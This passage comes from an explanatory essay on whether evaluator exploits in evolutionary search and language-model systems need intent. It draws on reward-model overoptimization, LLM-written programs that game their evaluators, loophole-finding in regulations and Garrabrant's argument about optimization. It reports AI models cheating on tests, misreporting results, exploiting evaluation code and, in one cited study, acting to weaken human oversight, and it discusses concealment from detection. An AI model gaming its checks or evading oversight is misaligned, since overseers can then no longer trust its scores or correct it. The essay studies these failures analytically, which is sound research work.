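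A stricter evaluator may be the better protection where one is possible. Oved and colleagues also used the circle problem, with an evaluator that validates each program's output. They found no exploit among the best programs from 120 runs. The two studies used different models, and Vesper's agents worked in a copy of the project that included the evaluation code, so the comparison does not isolate the evaluator's effect.

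### Independent samples against evolution

Exploits in these systems could come mainly from selection, which multiplies any program that scores well, or from the model, which writes the programs. One way to find out which is to remove evolution and have the model write many programs independently, each from the task description alone.

Oved and colleagues' token study compared evolution with independent sampling, using the 600 logged runs from the five tasks and 8,000 independent samples per task. They matched the two methods by tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. An evolutionary step used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, because the prompt includes earlier programs, while an independent sample used between 4,000 and 6,000. Earlier comparisons had matched the number of programs, which gave evolution about six times as much computing.

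The table shows their results after they removed exploits. A ratio of 1 means that the two methods did equally well.

| Task | Evolution's best score divided by sampling's | Evolved runs whose best program was an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Placing points in a triangle (Heilbronn problem) | 1.23 to 1.28 | 0 of 120 |
| Circle packing | 1.01 to 1.04 | 0 of 120 |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.02 to 1.04 | 3 of 120 |
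| Planning a data broadcast (Cloudcast) | 0.99 to 1.05 | 2 of 113 sent no data, 2 of 113 misreported their price |
| Scheduling requests to language-model servers (PRISM) | 1.00 | 22 of 120 |

Evolution beat sampling by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 pairings of task and system. The check for exploits reduced AdaEvolve's apparent advantage over sampling on the scheduling task from a factor of 5.06 to 1.02.

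Evolution's 4% lead over independent sampling is large for circle packing, where AlphaEvolve's result is less than 0.1% above the human record. The advantage also depends on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution beat sampling by 30% on average across the three computing tasks. The comparison stopped when the pool of samples ran out, while the evolved scores were still rising, so the margins for evolution are lower bounds.

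For the scheduling exploit, the ratio of 5.06 implies that the best independent sample scored about 4,200, so sampling apparently did not find the three-transaction schedule. But evolution rarely found an incomplete schedule either. Only three of 120 runs ended with one, and the 120 runs tried 24,000 programs in total. If each of the three runs discovered its exploit once, that is one discovery per 8,000 programs, and 8,000 independent samples would miss something that rare 37% of the time. The result is therefore compatible with the model writing such programs equally often in both settings. Selection had a clearer effect after the discovery, when it filled a third of a run with copies.

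The choice of model may also matter. Ishibashi and colleagues found exploits only with the more capable of their two models and concluded that better models write more of them, but they tested only one task. Oved and colleagues found no incomplete schedules among 118 winning programs written with Gemini 2.5 Flash. If the true rate were the same as with gpt-5-mini, though, a sample of that size would still contain none about 5% of the time.

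### Searching for loopholes in written rules

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) directly compares search methods in 72 simulated regulatory settings, 32 of which reconstruct real rules as they stood before legislators or regulators closed a known loophole. A language model received the rules and scoring criteria and proposed strategies for getting a high score. Nobody told it to look for loopholes. A second language model acted as the simulator, turning each strategy into actions and a score.

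The researchers then measured how many of the historical loopholes each method rediscovered, giving every method the same number of attempts.

| Method | Historical loopholes found | Share of proposed strategies that matched one |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model on the scores by reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 90.85% |
| Independent sampling | 53.75% | 84.34% |
| Evolution, with a model combining and altering strategies | 53.44% | 78.73% |
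| Repeated prompting with a growing list of closed loopholes | 42.81% | 79.32% |

Evolution and independent sampling found almost the same share of the loopholes. Training the model found 7.5 percentage points more than sampling, a moderate gain over 32 settings. A third language model judged whether a strategy matched a loophole. It agreed with human judges on 93 of 100 test pairs, so some of the smaller differences could come from its mistakes. Liu and colleagues also asked models directly for loopholes, but only to measure how often the models refused, so the study gives no figure for how well direct asking works.

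A model that received no feedback could find most of the loopholes, so selection on the score was not necessary. The prompt did, however, put some pressure on the model to score highly.

### What these exploits reveal about intent

Unlike a genetic algorithm, a language model might represent how its evaluator works, because the prompt describes the task and the model's training data include many examples of tests and ways around them. To have intent under the working definition, it would have to predict that a program will get an undeserved high score and write the program for that reason. Selection works the same way in both kinds of search, so any intent would have to be in the language model.

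The exploits are weak evidence that a model wrote them deliberately. A schedule with three transactions could come from an ordinary bug, such as a loop that ends too early, which selection then rewarded. The prompts that crashed the servers could have grown longer for other reasons before any of them caused a crash. A model that improves a program already containing an exploit may not have noticed the exploit.

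The redefined list is harder to explain as an accident, because a false length is useful mainly to a program that something else will measure. But the evidence is one sentence from an interview, without the code or any reasoning the model produced. Terms like "cheating", which Georgiev and colleagues put in quotation marks and the mathematicians used freely, describe the result but don't show how it came about.

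Vesper's agents had the best opportunity to plan an exploit, since they could read the evaluation code and reason over several steps. They could also run the evaluator during a session, so they could have found an exploit without predicting it, through a small evolutionary loop of trying things and keeping what scored well.

Liu and colleagues showed their model pairs of plans and asked which would score higher in the simulator, and it could not reliably pick the right one. They take this as evidence that the strategies exploited gaps in the rules rather than quirks of the simulator. The result also means that the model found loopholes without being able to predict their scores well, although it may still have understood that a rule left something out.

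Researchers could run a similar test on the program-writing systems by asking the model, before the evaluator runs a new program, what score it expects and whether the program does the whole task. A model that predicted a very high score for a schedule it knew to be incomplete would meet the first half of the working definition. Researchers could then hide the evaluation code in some runs and see whether exploits became rarer, which would show whether the model had been using that code.

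## Does exploitation need intent?

If an exploit is a high score that comes from an error in the evaluator, exploitation does not need intent. Sims's toppling creatures and Feldt's braking programs earned such scores without predicting anything about how the evaluator worked. Some people who accept these cases hold that gaming a measure takes an agent with a goal, so the cases are only failures of measurement. Others argue that a strong search does what an adversary would do, whether or not anything in it has a goal. Some philosophers of biology treat talk of purpose in evolution as a useful way to describe the effects of selection.

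### Gaming as something only agents do

Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of adversarial failure supports reserving the word "gaming" for agents. The online post *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions* quotes their description of one form, in which an agent acts "knowing the regulator will apply different selection pressure". Nothing in a genetic algorithm knows what the designer will do, so under this definition Punch's stacked carbon atoms are only an extremal failure.

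The same passage makes the boundary less sharp. Among the ways an agent can cause the failure, it lists creating extremal effects and worsening the regressional error that is always present. An adversary therefore doesn't need a special kind of flaw. If an evaluator records a meaningless force as zero, the bug is the same whether a random mutation or a saboteur triggered it. The definition depends on how somebody arrived at the flaw, which can't be determined from the score.

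Described without its history, the GenProg program that deleted the correct answers looks like a deliberate cheat. But the deletion gave every other candidate a perfect score too, so the program gained no advantage over its competitors, and a cheat who wanted to win would have had little reason to do it.

Language models allow a more controlled test than these stories do. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI studied reward models, which predict how much people will like an answer. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used one large reward model, the "gold model", in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons, then selected answers that the smaller models scored highly.

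Their simplest method is called best-of-*n*. A language model writes *n* answers to a prompt, and a program keeps the one with the highest score. The language model learns nothing from the score, so this amounts to a single round of selection without offspring. As *n* grew, the gold model's score for the chosen answers first rose and then fell, following the formula

gold score = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

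Here *d* measures how far selection has moved the answers away from what the language model usually writes, and *α* and *β* are constants for a given reward model. For best-of-*n*, *d* is the square root of ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The gold score peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers chose the formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, then tested its predictions for *n* up to 60,000.

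They attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to extremal failure, because strong selection reaches answers unlike those the smaller reward models learned from. Regressional error with normal distributions would slow the score's rise but could not reverse it. They did not expect their results to include adversarial failure, since their models were "not powerful enough to implement adversarial strategies". They warn that their formulas may stop working once models are powerful enough.

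That statement about the models is a judgement, since the experiments did not measure whether any model was acting strategically. The gap between the two kinds of score was almost the same for language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, which is loosely consistent with the statement. If exploiting the reward model had depended on how capable the language model was, the larger one might have shown a wider gap, but the researchers compared only two sizes.

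People who reserve the word "gaming" for agents can accept all of these results, since their claim is only about terminology. Restricting the word this way becomes misleading if somebody infers that a failure without an agent must be mild. In these experiments, selection made the answers worse without having any goal, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that stronger selection can do harm even if nobody is working against the designer.

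### Search as a stand-in for an adversary

Lehman and colleagues advise designers to adopt "an adversarial mindset" and look for ways an agent could exploit decisions that seem harmless, though they also describe evolution as lacking foresight. The advice is consistent with this description because imagining a cheat can help designers predict which flaws will matter, even if the flaws turn up through thousands of random changes.

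Scott Garrabrant, who co-authored the taxonomy, gives a statistical reason for this in his 2018 post *Optimization Amplifies*. He argues that any optimization, adversarial or not, can turn a very small probability of error into a large one.

His first example uses random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A single number exceeds 4 about 0.003% of the time. (The post gives 0.006%, which is the chance of landing more than 4 from zero in either direction.) If a program draws 24,060 numbers, the number of trials in a run of Sims's system, and keeps the largest, that number exceeds 4 about 53% of the time. With a million draws, the largest is practically certain to exceed 4.

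His second example concerns small mistakes in the target. Suppose a program draws *n* random numbers between 0 and 1 and keeps the one furthest from 0.499. The upper end of the range is slightly further away than the lower end, so the number it keeps is more likely to come from the upper end. If the target is 0.501 instead, the lower end has the advantage. The chance that the number comes from the upper end is 1 − (0.998^*n*)/2 for the first target and (0.998^*n*)/2 for the second.

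| Numbers drawn | Winner near 1 if the target is 0.499 | Winner near 1 if the target is 0.501 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 93% | 7% |
| 24,060 | practically 100% | practically 0% |

An engineer comparing ten designs would hardly notice a target that is off by 0.002. In a search through 24,060 designs, the same error determines which design wins. This is the best argument for treating a strong search as if it were hostile. The designer has to tolerate less error as the search gets stronger, as they would against an opponent.

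The argument applies only to flaws that the search can reach. Garrabrant's examples assume that the program draws from the whole range, so the extreme values are always available. An evolving population explores only the tiny part of its design space that its mutations and the intermediate scores lead it to. A designer who runs a genetic algorithm for a few days usually doesn't have to assume that it will find a flaw that needs twenty exact settings, as a security engineer has to assume of an opponent.

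A genetic algorithm also doesn't specifically look for flaws. Some alignment researchers distinguish between using a grade to choose among plans and building a system that aims for a high grade. A person who rates three plans and takes the highest-rated one risks overestimating it slightly. A system that aims for the rating itself has a reason to seek out whatever would fool the rater, and to keep doing so as the rater improves. Sims's program used scores only to choose among creatures. The practical difference shrinks as the number of candidates grows, because a search over every possible plan would include the plans that fool the rater most.

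A search might also produce an adversary, a candidate that has a model of its evaluator. If the candidates are programs written in a rich enough language, some possible programs work out how the evaluator scores them and act on what they find. Selection could favour one of these even though the variation is still blind. The evolved cases offer little evidence about whether this happens, because their candidates had so little room for such a model. Floreano's robots, for example, had a single connection from each input to each output.

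### Purpose as a useful description

Biologists often say that an animal hides in order to avoid predators, without meaning that the animal has thought it through. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the reasons why such traits are beneficial "free-floating rationales". Such a reason can explain why a trait spread even though no mind ever represented that reason. In Ofria's experiment, stopping during the test spread because it kept fast organisms from being removed, though no organism had this in mind.

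In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher of biology Samir Okasha distinguishes treating an evolved organism as an agent with a goal from treating natural selection itself as an agent that chooses among variants. He thinks treating organisms as agents can be justified when their traits work together towards one overall goal, but he is much more doubtful about treating selection as one.

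Ofria's organisms fit Okasha's condition reasonably well, since both stopping in the test and copying faster elsewhere contributed to reproduction. Describing them as "trying to avoid removal" also leads to the correct prediction that a population would evolve another way past a changed test. But the description would mislead anyone who expected a single organism to work out the new test.

Describing evolution itself as having a plan is less useful. Lehman and colleagues write that evolution has its own "agenda", distinct from the programmer's, when they discuss a problem called bloat. In genetic programming, which evolves computer programs, the programs tend to grow longer over the generations and fill up with code that does nothing. Random changes usually damage a program, but a change that lands in useless code does no harm, so programs with more useless code have more undamaged offspring.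 Eventually the programs become so large that running them slows the search.

Little planning lies behind this growth, although it looks like the pursuit of a private goal because robustness never appeared in the fitness function. In a related experiment, researchers let the mutation rate itself evolve, expecting better results, but evolution reduced it until mutations stopped. Most mutations are harmful, so lineages with fewer of them did better for a while, but a population cannot improve without mutations. An agent that wanted high scores in the long run would not have given up its only means of raising them. Evolution has an agenda here only in the sense that it favors short-term success in leaving offspring.

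AI researchers have adopted a definition that avoids the problem. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), at the AI company DeepMind, define specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". The designer intends the outcome, and the system need not intend anything. The definition covers both Krčah's falling poles and the researchers' own example of a student who copies a classmate's homework. Only the student knows what was wanted, so we can't infer anything about a system's mind from the fact that its behaviour fits the definition.

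### Problems with the evidence

The most serious objection is that the best-known cases were selected because they made good stories. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 from 90 submissions, and people submitted stories because they had something surprising to tell. Nobody counted the runs that produced no exploit, so the collection cannot show how common exploits are. A hundred stories could come from 1,000 runs if one in ten produced a memorable exploit, or from 100,000 runs if one in a thousand did.

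This objection does little to weaken the claim that exploitation can happen without intent, because one well-documented case is enough to show that it's possible, however many runs were uneventful. But the objection is decisive against using selected stories to judge how often exploitation happens. Lehman and colleagues suggest that surprise "may indeed be a universal property of all complex evolving systems", which goes well beyond what such stories can support. They propose a survey of how often researchers are surprised, but note that it would still depend on self-reports.

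The collected stories also leave out exploits that nobody noticed, so they could understate the problem as well as overstate it. Details of individual cases may be unreliable too, as the two conflicting accounts of Feldt's bug show.

Qi's team at MIT checked all of GenProg's published patches and found that very few were correct. Passing the tests was therefore a poor guide to correctness in this one system on one benchmark. The study gives no comparable rate for evolved robots or creatures.

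A second objection is that the evaluators were crude. A check that accepts an empty list as correctly sorted is easy to exploit, and so is a simulator that takes long time steps. In several cases, correcting the fault ended the exploit. But not every evaluator was crude. Physicists considered the energy model for carbon well tested, people had played *Q\*bert* for decades, and libtiff's developers had written the test scripts that GenProg's patches passed.

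Better evaluators seem to reduce the problem gradually. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the constant *β*, which governs the fall in the gold score, shrank smoothly as the reward model grew. More training data generally helped too, once a reward model had at least about 2,000 comparisons. A better evaluator can therefore tolerate more selection before actual quality starts to fall. The experiments did not identify a size at which the problem disappears, and the largest reward model tested had 3 billion parameters.

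Another objection is that the cunning comes from the person telling the story. Hindsight bias is people's tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once they know about it. Lehman and colleagues mention it to defend the experimenters, since a reader who already knows about a bug may wonder how anyone missed it. Knowing the outcome can also tempt people to describe the search as though it had been heading towards the exploit, because the parts of a finished exploit fit together.

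One way to check whether a story of exploitation needs intent is to retell it using only what happened to individual candidates. "The organisms learned to play dead" becomes "the system removed mutants that copied themselves quickly during the test and kept those that didn't". The second version explains the same events and predicts the same results without assuming any cunning. Surprise is also a poor measure of cleverness, because it depends on the observer. Lehman and colleagues define it as a difference between what an experimenter expected and what happened, and they report that researchers with more experience develop better intuitions about evolution. An exploit that surprises a student might therefore not surprise the student's supervisor.

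### What a model of the evaluator would add

Even if exploitation does not need intent, intent might still change which exploits a system can find and how hard they are to stop. An agent with a model of the evaluator would have five advantages over blind search, and the evolved cases can be checked for each of them.

The most obvious sign that a system has a model of a flaw is speed, because an agent that understood the flaw could exploit it on the first attempt. Some evolved exploits, such as the one in Feldt's braking programs, also appeared quickly, probably because the flaw was easy to trigger. Speed is evidence of a model only when an exploit is too rare to find by luck. For example, ten random tries would find a particular combination of 20 yes-or-no settings in only about one in 100,000 searches, so a system that found it that quickly would almost certainly have had information about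 the evaluator. Speed therefore has to be compared with random search, and no evolved case in the collection includes a comparison that points to a model. In the GenProg study that did compare them, random search was usually faster than evolution.

Exploits that earn no partial credit are a harder test for evolution. An agent with a model can plan all the steps before it acts, even if each step earns nothing by itself. No evolved exploit in the collection clearly required many exact steps that earned nothing along the way. Triggering the blinking platforms in *Q\*bert* took a particular sequence of moves, but ordinary good play brought the networks close to it. In the Avida experiments by Lenski's team, the EQU function evolved only in populations that were also rewarded for simpler functions.

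An agent might also apply what it had learned to a new evaluator. An evolved design could benefit from a flaw in a new evaluator only if it was the same flaw. A tall creature would topple in any simulator with gravity and earn an undeserved score from any rule that rewards speed during the fall. Somebody who understood why toppling worked could look for other rules that reward the starting position, including rules for swimming or jumping. No evolved creature did that, and Thompson's circuit did not work outside the conditions in which it had evolved.

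In the evolved cases, only populations adapted to a defender. Ofria's organisms got past his second test, Krčah's next set of creatures beat his second rule, and the robots with blue lights responded to changes in one another over hundreds of generations. Each time, new variants had to arise and be scored after the defence had changed. An agent with a model could respond within a single trial or prepare for a defence it expected. The populations that evolved their mutation rates down to zero instead lost the ability to adapt to later changes.

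Among the evolved cases, those involving concealment most resemble what an agent might do. Ofria's organisms copied themselves quickly in the live population, but his test recorded no copying. They effectively concealed their copying, although they did so through a fixed response to certain numbers.

Another case shows how easily people describe a process as hiding when nothing in it intends to hide. Researchers using Aevol, a program that simulates the evolution of bacteria-like organisms, evolved populations that secreted a substance useful to their neighbours. They then increased the fitness penalty for producing it. Most populations soon lost the genes responsible, but some kept them even when the researchers repeated the experiment many times from the same starting population. In those populations, the secretion genes often shared a stretch of DNA with genes for essential metabolism.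 A mutation that stopped the secretion usually damaged the metabolism too, so selection removed the mutation. Lehman and colleagues title the story "Costly Genes Hiding from Natural Selection", but the genes were protected by their location in the DNA.

An agent that can predict how its behaviour will be judged could conceal that behaviour before anyone had penalized it. Selection can favour concealment only after detection has lowered some candidates' scores, because it acts on differences in score that have already occurred.

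### The contrast with recent AI systems

Recent language models can read an evaluator's code and reason about it, so they could have the advantages that evolution lacks. Their exploits have also become large enough to affect how people measure AI. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In a June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR reported that this estimate depended on how it scored the attempts in which the model had cheated. That result doesn't establish why the model cheated.

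Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* in November 2025. The study bears more directly on what a model represents. Researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests and then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to programming. In some of these tests it acted to weaken human oversight.

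When the researchers told the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable in that setting, it still exploited them, but most of the other misconduct did not appear, even though the scores rewarded the same behaviour with or without that statement. A genetic algorithm would have produced the same candidates whatever the designer said about the task, because neither its mutations nor its selection step uses such statements.

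This suggests that the model associated cheating with other kinds of misconduct, and that the instructions weakened the association. Ellefsen's food-choosing networks had almost no connections, so they could not have formed a comparable association. The study does not show intent in the narrow sense, since a model could associate cheating with bad behaviour without predicting its scores. The researchers had also taught the model about the exploits and chosen tasks where they worked, so the study does not measure how often this happens in ordinary training.

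### Implications for arguments about catastrophic risk

Some arguments that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe depend on a system that plans against its designers. People who reserve the word "gaming" for agents can reasonably say that evolved creatures provide no evidence that AI systems will do this. The evolved cases don't help show that future systems will have goals of their own, that those goals will conflict with the designers', or that the systems will understand how people supervise them, and the argument needs all three.

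Even if the word "exploitation" is reserved for agents, the remaining failures can still be dangerous. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) discusses a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which leaving some human preferences out of an AI system's goal can be catastrophic when the system makes the best possible use of its resources. Under certain conditions, the loss has no limit, whatever the optimization method. The catastrophe requires no deception or hostility, but it does require an optimizer powerful enough to redirect the resources that people depend on. The model assumes such an optimizer and does not show that anyone will build one.

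If strong search resembles an adversary, a designer who relies on an imperfect measure has reason to worry as the search gets stronger, even with convincing evidence that the system wants nothing. But a flaw in an evaluator doesn't by itself endanger anyone. Nearly all the evolved exploits affected only a score inside a computer, and at worst they wasted a run and caused some embarrassment. A few had effects outside the score. GenProg's program deleted real files, and one of its patches would have reopened a security hole for anyone who installed it. How much harm an exploit can do depends on what the candidate can act on, which the strength of the search doesn't determine.

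Describing a system as if it had purposes can help people predict it, and researchers may find this as useful for AI systems as biologists do for animals. But the description is less reliable in new conditions. The apparent goal of Ofria's organisms summarized which variants had survived his tests, so it could not show what an organism would do in an environment unlike any its ancestors had met. Arguing that an AI system will pursue a goal after its circumstances change therefore requires evidence about what the system represents, which a history of selection for that behaviour does not provide.

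*Extinction Risks from AI* cites the collection by Lehman and colleagues alongside several other studies of Goodhart's law, and notes that none of them directly addresses which models could teach us about failures on the scale of human extinction. Experiments with evolved creatures can show that a high score does not always mean the intended goal was met. To learn about catastrophe, a researcher would need a model in which the optimizer can affect the people who set the score, and in which restarting the program does not undo the effects of a mistake. The evolutionary experiments had neither feature, because their designers could always stop the run, correct the evaluator and begin again.
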